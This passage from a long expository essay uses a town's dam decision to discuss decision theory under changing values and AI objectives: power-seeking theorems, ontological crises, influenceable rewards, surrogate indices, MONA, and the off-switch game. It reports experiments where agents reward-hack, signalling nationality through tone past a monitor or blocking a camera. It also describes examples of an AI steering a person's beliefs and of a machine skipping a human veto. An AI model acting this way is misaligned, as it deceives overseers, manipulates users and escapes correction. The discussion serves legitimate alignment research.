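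He also objects to counting the ways an agent's rewards could be rearranged, because an agent acts on the rewards it has, so the count does not show how it will behave. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that designers do not choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues concede that some reward functions may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones, but warn that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

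In another objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so designers might make an agent safe just by telling it about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then the number of states each choice makes reachable is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

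This objection also applies to the town. A lake where people could use 50 kinds of boat does not offer 50 times the flexibility of a lake where they could use one. Counting options gives a sensible answer only if the planner's categories reflect what people might care about. The even split of the catch-all depended on a similar choice of categories.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow studied agents with randomly chosen desires and found that they are biased towards choices that leave them more choices later. Gallow uses "bias" to mean only that the probability of such a choice is greater than 1/N when there are N choices, so with 1,000 choices, a probability just above 0.1 percent is enough. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might close off options, since it could leave an agent with fewer others to deal with.

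In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original claim. His decision trees allow an agent to have any utility function over the final outcomes, so he does not need Turner and colleagues' assumption that rewards add up over time. He concludes that the idea that power is useful for most goals is partly true but may not predict much, because we cannot always tell which of two choices gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The idea is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would have every option that a weaker agent has, so the comparison would no longer depend on its goals.

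The town is far from that position. A dam and a small reservoir would each keep open some uses that the other would not, so the advice to keep options open does not determine which to build. The town would need to estimate which uses its residents are more likely to want, including uses that nobody has thought of yet.

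## What to maximise when discoveries change values

The town needs some idea of how people's values may change to judge which uses of the valley they will want. Suppose the council has three aims: to supply enough water, protect the native trout and preserve a landscape that residents love. Cheap desalination would give it a better way to supply water, but the aim would stay the same. If geneticists found that the "native trout" were two species, one of them common in other rivers, the council would no longer be sure what it was trying to protect. If residents who loved the open valley came to love a lake instead, the aim itself would have changed.

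Ordinary utility maximisation suits only the desalination case, because the same utility function applies there before and after the discovery. After the discovery about trout, the function gives no definite value to an outcome in which one species survives and the other dies out. After the change in taste, there are two utility functions, which rank the outcomes differently.

### When the terms of an aim stop making sense

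An agent's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to describe the world. Peter de Blanc, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), calls it an ontological crisis when an agent replaces its ontology and finds that its goal has no clear meaning in the new one. In one of his examples, an agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches from classical to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, and the agent then cannot work out how much it values any state.

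Designers could avoid the problem by defining utility over the agent's observations, as in the original version of AIXI. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about changes in the world. A reward signal only stands in for those changes, and the agent might manipulate it. He prefers to translate the old utility function into the new model:

1. Describe each model as a finite set of states, with probabilities for how each action changes the state and for what the agent's sensors show in each state.
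2. Look for a mapping φ that gives, for each new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old state. Look for a second mapping in the other direction.
3. Choose the pair of mappings that lets each model imitate the other most closely. For example, translate a new state into the old model, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate the prediction back. It should match what the new model predicts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the mismatch.
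4. Give each new state *n* the average utility of the old states *o* to which it may correspond:

U_new(n) = Σ φ(o | n) × U_old(o)

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best mapping from ten runs of de Blanc's program, and the values that mapping implies for the agent's goal and for another possible goal, standing in the old third cell.

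| New cell | Corresponds to old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation preserves the original goal but makes the other goal ambiguous. The old third cell was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, and in the longer corridor those are different cells. The mapping gives the higher value to the cell next to the right end. If the programmer chose the third cell because there was a lamp two steps from the left end, the agent should stand in the middle cell instead. Neither model includes the lamp, so comparing them cannot reveal this.

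The best mapping may also not be unique. De Blanc's program found several local optima, which are mappings that no small change improves. Reversing both corridors and swapping the actions "left" and "right" also leaves the problem unchanged. Every mapping therefore has a mirror image with the same score, so a mapping that treats the two sides differently ties with a different mapping.

Two mappings can have the same score but give the agent different goals. Suppose the old model contains two rooms that look the same, that the agent is equally likely to reach from anywhere else, and in which its actions have the same effects. Its goal is to be in one particular room of the two. Swapping the rooms in any mapping leaves the score unchanged but moves the goal to the other room.

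De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It needs finite models with the same sensors and actions, and takes too much computation for large models. He suggests that programmers could translate the utility function into a family of models before they switch the agent on. This would prepare the agent for any model in the family, but not for a theory of physics that nobody has thought of yet.

The town could resolve its problem by asking why it wanted to protect the trout. If it valued them because they lived nowhere else, it should protect only the rare species. If it valued them for the anglers, it should probably protect both species. But the council may have cared about both reasons without having to choose between them. It would then have to make a new decision about its values, because its existing ones do not determine whether to protect one species or both.

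### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people sometimes cannot assign a value to an outcome even when they can name it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that transformative experiences teach people what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and also change what they care about.

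The main example in Paul's *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) is having a first child:

1. To choose rationally, people must be able to estimate the value of each outcome.
2. People usually decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for them, so the values depend largely on that.
3. They cannot know what it would be like until they have a child.
4. They therefore cannot estimate the values, and a decision based on such an estimate is not rational, whether they choose to have a child or not.

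Paul compares a prospective parent to Mary, the scientist in philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour, but she doesn't know what it is like to see red. Paul adds that Mary cannot know whether seeing red will delight or frighten her. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience* quotes Paul calling the problem "doubly serious" because the experience can also change the preferences by which a person would judge it.

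The main objection is that people can estimate an experience's value without knowing exactly what it will be like. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) argues that a new experience often resembles familiar ones closely enough for people to judge how much they would like it. In the three philosophers' mystery box example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, everyone who looks inside the box has a good experience but cannot describe it. A person can rationally decide to look because, as in the chess example, she can predict how good the result will be without knowing the details.

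The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, builds a method from this objection by treating a person's own utilities as unknown facts about the world and giving them probabilities. Suppose a survey of similar people finds that 70 percent greatly value being a parent and 30 percent do not. If parenthood has a utility of 90 for the 70 percent and 40 for the 30 percent, its expected utility is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75.

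Paul objects that a person who relies on other people's reports does not choose authentically, from her own point of view. Pettigrew answers that he would use the survey only as evidence about himself, and would ignore it if he learned that the respondents' values differed drastically from his in everything else. His answer seems right, though he still has to find people like him in the relevant respects.

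Pettigrew's method is harder to apply to discoveries than to parenthood, because millions of people can report on being a parent but nobody has lived with a technology that does not exist yet. He points out that possible utilities are numbers, so the planner can list them without describing the experience. She still needs evidence to decide how probable each number is, as she did for the value of a catch-all.

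### Weighing the values of different selves

People may know how their values will change and still not know what to do. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She would find police work frustrating now because it leaves little room for self-direction. But if she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

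Pettigrew proposes that she treat herself as a group of past, present and future selves. The utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of the utilities that these selves give it:

U(outcome) = Σ βⱼ × uⱼ(outcome)

Here uⱼ is the utility function of the self at time j, and βⱼ is the weight on that self. Suppose the present Aneri values conservation at 70 and police work at 40, and as a police officer she would come to value police work at 72. Her values would not change if she chose conservation. If her later self has weight w and her present self has weight 1 − w, police work is worth 40 + 32w and conservation is worth 70. She should join the police only if w is above about 0.94.

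The town could use the same method. The dam is worth 68 to residents now, but would be worth 53 if they came to value a free-flowing river. The reservoir is worth 62 either way. If the town gives the later values weight w, the dam is worth 68 − 15w, so it is the better choice only if w is below 40 percent.

The most pressing problem is how to set the weights. A planner could give less weight to selves whose values differ more from her present ones. This would let a left-wing voter largely ignore the right-wing views she may hold in 30 years. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a more extreme case, in which a young Russian socialist expects to inherit a fortune and fears it will change him. The socialist asks his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if he loses his ideals. But Pettigrew also sees a kind of chauvinism in giving less weight to selves with different values. It would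 be a mistake for someone to decide against adopting a child just because the values he would have as a parent differ from his present ones.

Giving all the weight to later selves also causes problems. In Pettigrew's book, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, the risk is gone. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love her child so much that she would not swap that child for any other. She can predict that she will be glad of her choice, but this hardly seems a good reason not to wait.

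According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people, and that he needs to compare the strength of different selves' preferences, which is difficult. The town's choice depends on that comparison. With equal weights, the dam is worth 60.5 and the reservoir 62. Doubling every number on the present residents' scale would not change any choice they make by themselves, but it would put the dam ahead, at 94.5 to 93. Pettigrew proposes a way to match the scales of different selves, but the encyclopedia leaves open whether it succeeds.

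### When a planner can influence the values

Planners may also change the values by which people later judge them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using an extended Markov decision process. Their model tracks both the state of the world and a person's "cognitive state", meaning everything that affects how the person judges what happens. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can move the person from one state to another.

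Including the person's values in the description of the state would let a planner predict how those values will change, but somebody would still have to decide which reward function should score each step.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would object at first, which costs the system 100. Once he believed the theories, he would value each further one at 100. Suppose doing nothing is worth zero and the system scores each step by what Bob wants at the time. Over H steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns:

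−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

The system should therefore convert him whenever it looks more than two steps ahead. If it used only his original values, it would leave him alone.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives:

| Objective | How the agent chooses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the person's values at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
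| Final | By the values at the end | Ignores what the person wanted earlier |
| Initial | By the values at the start | Can lock those values in, or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | By the values the person would have had if the agent had done nothing | Gives up on helping people improve their values beyond that, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time | By current values, without changing how values would have evolved | May allow little except doing nothing |
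| Myopic | By current values, one step ahead | Makes the agent less capable and can still reward influence |
| Privileged | By one set of values that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | By all the values the person could come to have | May allow only doing nothing |

An agent that maximises the initial objective may act against a person's later values, even though it gains nothing by changing the values that score it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that followed his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would rate each later step −10.

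A shorter horizon can remove some reasons to influence people, because the agent has less time to benefit. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of problems, an agent with the real-time objective will change a person's values if it looks far enough ahead and the change leads to a higher average reward in the long run. But an agent with a short horizon can overlook the later harm from its influence. A system that looks only one step ahead will recommend clickbait because it attracts users today, even though it loses their trust later.

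ParetoUD accepts a plan only if it is no worse than doing nothing under every possible set of values. It then rules out a plan if another accepted plan is better under some set of values and at least as good under the rest. This resembles DiGiovanni's unanimity rule, with sets of values in place of probability distributions. Suppose doing nothing is worth 40 under both the present and later values of the town's residents, and the dam and the reservoir are each worth more than that under both. The dam is better than the reservoir under the present values but worse under the later ones, so the rule allows either.

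Carroll and colleagues assume that the planner knows every reward function a person could come to have and how actions lead to each one. Choosing an objective is hard even with this knowledge. A planner who cannot describe future discoveries in advance knows less, because the list of reward functions may be incomplete.

### The value of refining values

Planners can try to understand their present values better before comparing them with future ones. London and Mohseni prove a theorem like Good's, but about values instead of evidence. In it, an agent thinks about an act in more detail and distinguishes different ways of doing it.

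Suppose the town's value of 68 for the dam is an average over two designs, one that keeps the river flowing in summer and one that does not. The town has never compared the designs. It expects that, after some thought, it would value one at 78 and the other at 58, but it does not know which. If it commits to "a dam" now, it is equally likely to get either design, so the expected value is 68, whereas thinking first would let it choose the design worth 78.

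In general, let u₁ and u₂ be the values of the two versions after reflection, q the probability of the first version if the agent does not distinguish them, and U₀ the act's present value. Then:

E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂] = U₀

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The act's present value equals the average value the agent expects it to have after reflection.
- The agent thinks the two versions may differ in value.
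- Reflection costs nothing.
- Reflection makes the agent's existing commitments more precise and does not replace them.

London and Mohseni distinguish such refinement from the transformative experiences that Paul discusses, so their theorem does not cover residents who simply come to love different things. If residents' tastes changed so that the two designs were worth 60 and 46, the reservoir, at 62, would be the best plan. That is less than the dam's original 68, but the two figures are based on different sets of values, so comparing them does not show that the town has lost anything.

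To gain from distinguishing the versions, the agent must also be able to choose between them. A town does not gain in this way from distinguishing a dam whose lake turns toxic from one whose lake stays clean, because it cannot simply choose the clean lake.

London and Mohseni also account for the cost of reflection. If the agent expects each round of reflection to bring a smaller gain than the one before, it should continue as long as the expected gain from the next round at least covers its cost, as with the town's studies of desalination.

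Refinement can sometimes remove the need to weigh values against each other. London and Mohseni consider an agent with two conflicting values who discovers a version of an act that is better by both. The town might find that the dam with summer flow is worth 74 by its present values and 64 by the later ones. Both figures exceed the reservoir's 62, so the town could choose this dam however it weighted the two sets of values. But the town cannot count on finding such a design.

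### What people would want if better informed

Defenders of utility maximisation can reply that the town's deepest aim never changes. On their view, the council should aim for whatever its residents would want if they were better informed, and its present goals are only estimates of this. Desalination would be a better way to serve the same aim. The discovery about trout would help the council see what it had reason to protect, and a new love of the river would be evidence of what informed residents want. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which Carroll and colleagues classify as a privileged objective, is a proposal of this kind for AI systems.

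This turns a change of values into uncertainty about a fact, which expected utility can handle. Let r be the probability that better-informed residents would prize the river, which would lower the dam's value by 15. The dam's expected value is then 68 − 15r, so it is the better choice only if r is below 40 percent. Pettigrew's method gave the same threshold, but his w was a weight the town had to choose, whereas r is a probability the town can estimate from evidence. For example, r should be higher if other towns grew fond of their rivers after learning more about them.

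The appeal to informed preference therefore gives the council some guidance before the information arrives. It is a reason to fund research and to delay irreversible choices when waiting would do little harm. It is also a reason not to use misleading advertising to win approval for the dam, because approval based on false beliefs does not count. It still supports clear choices, such as mending the only water main.

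This approach gives less guidance about discoveries that nobody can describe. Informed residents might instead come to love the lake, with probability t, which would raise the dam's value by 15. The reservoir is then better only if r − t is above 40 percent. Without evidence about which change is more likely, the town has the same problem as when it had to decide which option unlisted discoveries would favour. DiGiovanni raised the same difficulty about guessing what an idealised self would prefer.

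There may also be no single answer to what a person would want if better informed. If Paul is right, only a parent fully knows what it is like to be a parent, but becoming one may also change what the person values. The informed parent and the informed childless person may then disagree without either being mistaken. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Cheragh knows that writing her novel would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she had not written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. To say which of these selves is better informed, she would need to know whether writing the novel would improve her judgement or only change her taste.

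Moving to a higher-order aim does not guarantee stability either. Pettigrew notes that someone who now wants to value friends above family may, after adopting a child, want to value family above friends. A still higher aim could settle the conflict, but it might change too. A defender can define the highest aim as the one that never changes, but the town would then need to know what that aim is before using it to choose between the dam and the reservoir.

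## Whether AI systems that optimise forecasts share the defect

A council can put off deciding what it ultimately values, but the designers of an AI system usually have to give it something to maximise before they can train it. If the results they care about will arrive too late for training, the designers can use a forecast-based objective, which scores the system's actions by a prediction of those results. Later discoveries can upset this objective just as they can the town's plan. The harm depends on what the system predicts, how soon experience corrects the prediction, and whether the correction covers new options, unsuspected consequences and changed values.

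### Where forecasts enter

Many reinforcement learning agents learn a value function, which predicts how much reward the agent will collect from each state onwards. Suppose an agent values a state at 60, then earns a reward of 5 and arrives in a state it values at 50. These add up to 55 (ignoring discounting), so the agent lowers its estimate for the first state part of the way from 60 to 55. It can make such a correction after every step, but 50 of the 55 is still a forecast. A mistake about distant rewards disappears only after those rewards arrive and the agent has adjusted all the earlier states in turn.

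If an unsuspected harm lowers the reward, the agent will eventually lower its value estimates for the states that lead to that harm. But it can't add an action that its designers left out. Even Zhu and colleagues' agent, which can cope with states it did not know existed, has a fixed list of actions. If people's values change, the agent will keep predicting the old reward until somebody changes the reward and retrains it.

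Other agents search a learned world model. The agent in *HaM-World* gives each imagined sequence of H actions this score:

score = Σ γᵏ × r̂ₖ + γᴴ × V̂

The sum runs over the next H steps, and r̂ₖ is the reward the model predicts k steps from now. V̂ is a learned value for the state the agent expects to reach after those H steps. An agent that plans only six steps ahead therefore still relies on a long-range forecast. If the reward were the same at every step forever and the discount factor γ were 0.99, the first six steps would account for only about 6 percent of the score, and V̂ would account for the rest.

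The agent observes the result of each action before it plans again, so it quickly corrects its forecast of the near future. It earned more reward than its rivals in all 12 tests in which the researchers changed the physics, delayed its actions or hid some of its observations. None of these changes gave it a new action or a new goal. To give it a new goal, its designers could keep its model of how actions change the world, but they would have to replace the predicted rewards and V̂.

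Companies that run recommender systems often judge a change by early signs such as clicks, though they want to know whether customers will stay. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less, according to a 2019 discussion cited in *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025). The outcome that would correct the forecast may not be known for months or years.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) bases part of the agent's reward on an overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be later.

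Language-model agents make forecasts in words or code. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), agents playing an unfamiliar game end each turn by predicting what their next actions will do, and can then check the prediction against the result. Such agents can write new tools, and a person can give them a new goal in plain language. How they interpret that goal still depends on their training, which rewarded things their developers had already chosen.

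| Source of the forecast | What it predicts | When experience corrects it | New options | Unsuspected consequences | Changed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | All later reward | After each step, but slowly for distant rewards | Only if designers add them | If they affect the reward | After a new reward and more training |
| Planner with a world model | The next few steps, plus a value for the rest | After each step for the near part | Only if designers add them | If they affect its observations or reward | After a new reward and end value |
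| Early signs | A long-term outcome | When the outcome arrives | If they work through the same early signs | If they affect the early signs | After a new choice of outcome |
| Overseer's approval | An action's later usefulness | When the overseer's opinion changes | If the overseer can see their use | If the overseer learns of them | If the overseer adopts the new values |
| Language-model agent | The results of its next actions | After each batch of actions | Sometimes, by writing tools | If it notices them | If somebody tells it, within the limits of its training |

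All five can take some discoveries into account after people make them. That is enough for a game the agent will play a million times. But a system that had already flooded the valley would lower its estimate of the dam's value too late.

### When early signs stop predicting late results

Forecasts from early signs have the longest wait for correction, so they depend most on an assumption about the future. Athey and colleagues set out a method that makes this assumption explicit:

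1. Take existing records that contain both the early measurements and the long-term outcome, and fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the measurements. Its prediction is called the surrogate index.
2. Run a short experiment on the new treatment, and take the same early measurements for people who receive it and people who do not.
3. Work out the index for each person. The difference between the two groups' averages is the estimated long-term effect.

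In symbols, with early measurements S, background characteristics X and long-term outcome Y:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The experiment must compare similar groups, which random assignment ensures. The early measurements must capture every way the treatment affects the outcome (surrogacy). Those measurements must also predict the outcome in the experiment as they did in the older records (comparability).

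Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. They hid Riverside's long-term results and tried to recover them with a formula fitted to three other sites. The programme actually raised employment in Riverside by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years.

| Quarters of early data | Early effect taken at face value | Surrogate index |
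|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true value. That is a good result, especially since the people in Riverside differed considerably from those at the other sites. The early effect alone was misleading because much of it faded. However, all four sites belonged to the same trial in the late 1980s, so the formula was fitted to the same years it was predicting. Anything that changed the labour market in those years would have affected both sets of records. A company that uses the method today has to fit its formula to the past and apply it to a future in which people may have discovered something new.

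Suppose the town learns from older dams that water stored in year 2 predicts benefits over 40 years well. Cheap desalination in year 15 would violate comparability, because stored water would be worth less than it was in the records. Algae that slowly poison the lake would violate surrogacy, because the dam would do harm that storage in year 2 does not reflect. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both assumptions as requiring the relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes to stay the same, and a discovery can change that relationship.

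New designs can break the relationship between early signs and the later outcome even when nothing else changes. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks on informative advertisements predict purchases, but a clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Also measuring the time people spend on the website would reduce the error. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a worse case, the surrogate paradox, in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention. A system that maximised engagement would then drive customers away. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) traces failures to hidden causes that affect both the outcome and either the treatment or the early signs, and to effects of the treatment on the outcome that bypass those signs.

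The records and the short experiment cannot reveal such a failure, because neither includes both the treatment and the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that if the outcome can take any value and either surrogacy or comparability fails, the data are consistent with any long-term effect. But if changed conditions shift the index by at most c for anyone, the estimated effect is off by at most 2c, and by less if the treatment barely changes the early signs. The town could use this bound without knowing what people will discover, but it would need some reason to believe a particular value of c.

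Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. The library would show which early signs have been reliable across places and programmes, but it would provide less evidence about a technology that changes what those signs mean.

### Relying on the overseer's foresight

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, use forecasts for a different reason. They want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want and may not detect. An ordinary agent can learn such a plan because later rewards reinforce earlier steps. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), changes what the agent maximises:

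Ordinary agent: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA agent: reward now + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can carry out a long plan, but it learns to take only steps that look useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. But it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

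MONA was tested in three artificial settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Approval depended on whether the tests were correct, not on whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so it earned a high reward for poor code. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on hidden tests.

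In the second, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept them using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always matched the right answer, and cash flow matched it 70 percent of the time. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and a monitor found nothing wrong. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

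In the third setting, an agent had to push a block into a hole on a grid, and a camera ended the task when a block went in. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to obstruct the camera and push in both blocks for extra reward, but the MONA agent did not. Farquhar and colleagues then added random errors to the approval. With larger errors, the agent needed a longer optimisation horizon to do the task, but there was still a horizon at which it performed well without cheating.

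These experiments show that limited foresight can be enough to guide an agent through short tasks. They do not test whether an overseer can judge how useful an action will be 20 years later. The first two settings had only two steps, and the approvals covered narrow matters that the researchers understood well.

An agent trained with MONA cannot learn good plans whose value the overseer fails to see. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts and later turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Deceptive problems like the finger trap raise the same difficulty, because the right first step looks like a mistake. If the town's engineers oversaw a research system, they might reject an odd experiment that would have led to cheap desalination. They could reduce this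 problem by approving some experiments for what they might learn from them, without predicting the result.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could also get help by commissioning a research team or opening a prediction market, though the agent might then learn tricks that the forecasters notice and the overseer does not. The safest approach is to approve only actions that would help the overseer finish the task personally, but this restricts the agent most. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still find and fix most reward hacking in other ways.

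MONA also gives up some learning from mistakes in exchange for protection against tampering. Popper's piecemeal reformers improve their policies by comparing results with expectations, but an overseer who rewards results also rewards faked ones. Approval under MONA therefore must not depend on what the agent's action actually led to. In one variation of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished the task and its result determined the approval. The model being trained went back to signalling nationality.

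### Attributes that the objective leaves out

An objective can also go wrong because it leaves out something people care about. In Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's model, from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), people value several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, but an agent's objective covers only some of them. The paper gives conditions under which continuing to optimise any such objective eventually makes people's overall utility arbitrarily low.

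Suppose a system divides 100 units of river flow between the water supply and the trout, but its objective mentions only the supply. Let the true value be ln(supply) + ln(trout), so that people badly want some of each. The system first uses the spare flow, then takes water from the trout:

| Water supply | Trout | Spare | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 6.8 |
| 70 | 30 | 0 | 7.6 |
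| 90 | 10 | 0 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.3 |

Optimising the incomplete objective helps at first. By the third row the gain is gone, and the value then falls without limit as the trout's share approaches zero. The system's own score rises throughout, so no one would notice the loss from that score.

The result does not mean that every incomplete objective is harmful. An attribute that needs none of the shared resources may be safe, and a system that stopped at the second row would have done some good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better if the agent has to leave unmentioned attributes unchanged, or if people can revise the objective while the system runs. Revision is more useful for discoveries because it lets people add an attribute nobody had thought of when writing the objective, but they have to notice the loss while they can still reverse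 it.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

The AI researcher Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy people's preferences, and that designers should not give it a fixed list of goals. In his proposal, the machine starts out uncertain about those preferences and learns about them from what people do.

A machine that is unsure whether its plan is good has a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it thinks a plan for the river has a 70 percent chance of being worth 10 to the town and a 30 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If residents know which is true and can veto the plan, asking them first has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues made this argument in *The Off-Switch Game*. It resembles Good's theorem, with the residents'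 decision as the free evidence.

The main objection is that people's real preferences may not be among those the machine considers. Suppose it assumes that residents care only about price and reliability, and the plan is worth 8 by either standard. In fact they love the river, and the plan is worth −20 to them. The machine also assumes that residents would wrongly veto a good plan one time in ten. By its calculation, acting is worth 8 and allowing a veto is worth 7.2, so it acts without allowing one. Ryan Carey described similar failures in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017).

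More evidence may make the machine's beliefs worse. If residents reject a cheap plan because it would harm the river, the only explanation available to the machine is that they care little about price. It might then offer them an expensive plan that harms the river just as much. The machine comes to believe the least bad explanation on its list, as the town did when it considered two wrong models of dry years.

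The machine could add a catch-all for preferences it has not thought of. Let c be the probability of an unlisted reason that makes the plan worth −20, and suppose residents would always veto the plan in that case. Then:

Act at once: 8(1 − c) − 20c = 8 − 28c

Allow a veto: 7.2(1 − c)

Allowing the veto is better if c is above about 4 percent. The machine does not need a description of the reason, because the residents know it. This makes the catch-all easier to use here than in the choice between the dam and the reservoir, where nobody knew which option a discovery would favour. But the designers still have to choose c and the size of the possible loss, and the method protects only preferences that residents already have. For example, if the residents do not know that a lake can turn toxic, and the machine's model omits this possibility too, nobody will use the veto.

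### Can a system with a fixed objective create knowledge?

Deutsch gives another reason for objecting to fixed objectives in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. He argues that a system with a fixed objective cannot be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that creates explanations as people do. He writes that every improvement in chess programs since Turing designed the first one in 1948 has come from confining them more tightly to moves that lead towards a set goal. A person playing chess can choose the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or invent a new game.

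Deutsch regards objectives as ideas that thinkers create and improve while searching, like other ideas. He concludes that developers who want an AGI must stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. He thinks Bayesian learning is not enough, because it can choose among existing guesses but cannot produce new ones. He also thinks that forcing creativity into one narrow purpose makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties.

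AlphaEvolve and GPT-6 Astra have found new mathematics while pursuing fixed goals, so a fixed goal does not prevent all discovery. Deutsch could accept this, since people chose the problems and the tests of success. His claim is about a general creator of knowledge, which would also have to decide which problems are worth solving.

A better objection is that natural selection has always favoured genes that leave more copies, yet it produced people who revise their own goals. So training an AI system by a fixed criterion need not give it a fixed goal. Deutsch does not rule out evolving an AGI inside a computer, but he says that such an experiment, if it succeeded, would be the most immoral in history because of the suffering along the way. His argument is therefore more convincing about what a finished AGI must be able to do than about how developers could make one.

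If training did produce such a system, its designers could no longer infer its goals from what they rewarded. Russell would want its ultimate aim to remain the satisfaction of human preferences. Deutsch considers that a form of slavery, and thinks that an AGI with full rights in an open society would have no inherent tendency towards violence. He bases this prediction on how people behave in such societies, which is weak evidence about a new kind of mind.

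### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

Since Deutsch's 2019 essay, AI systems have become much better at handling situations that nobody explained to them. The clearest evidence comes from a benchmark described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which places an agent in a simple visual game without telling it the rules or the goal. The agent has to work out both by acting and seeing what changes. Later levels keep the basic mechanics but add new objects or constraints.

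According to *VISTA* (2026), a completed level earns full marks if the agent uses no more actions than the human baseline, and partial marks if it uses more. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more. The organisation behind the benchmark reports results in two set-ups, or harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also lets a model use memory features that its developer designed for it.

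| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in March 2026 | Standard | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

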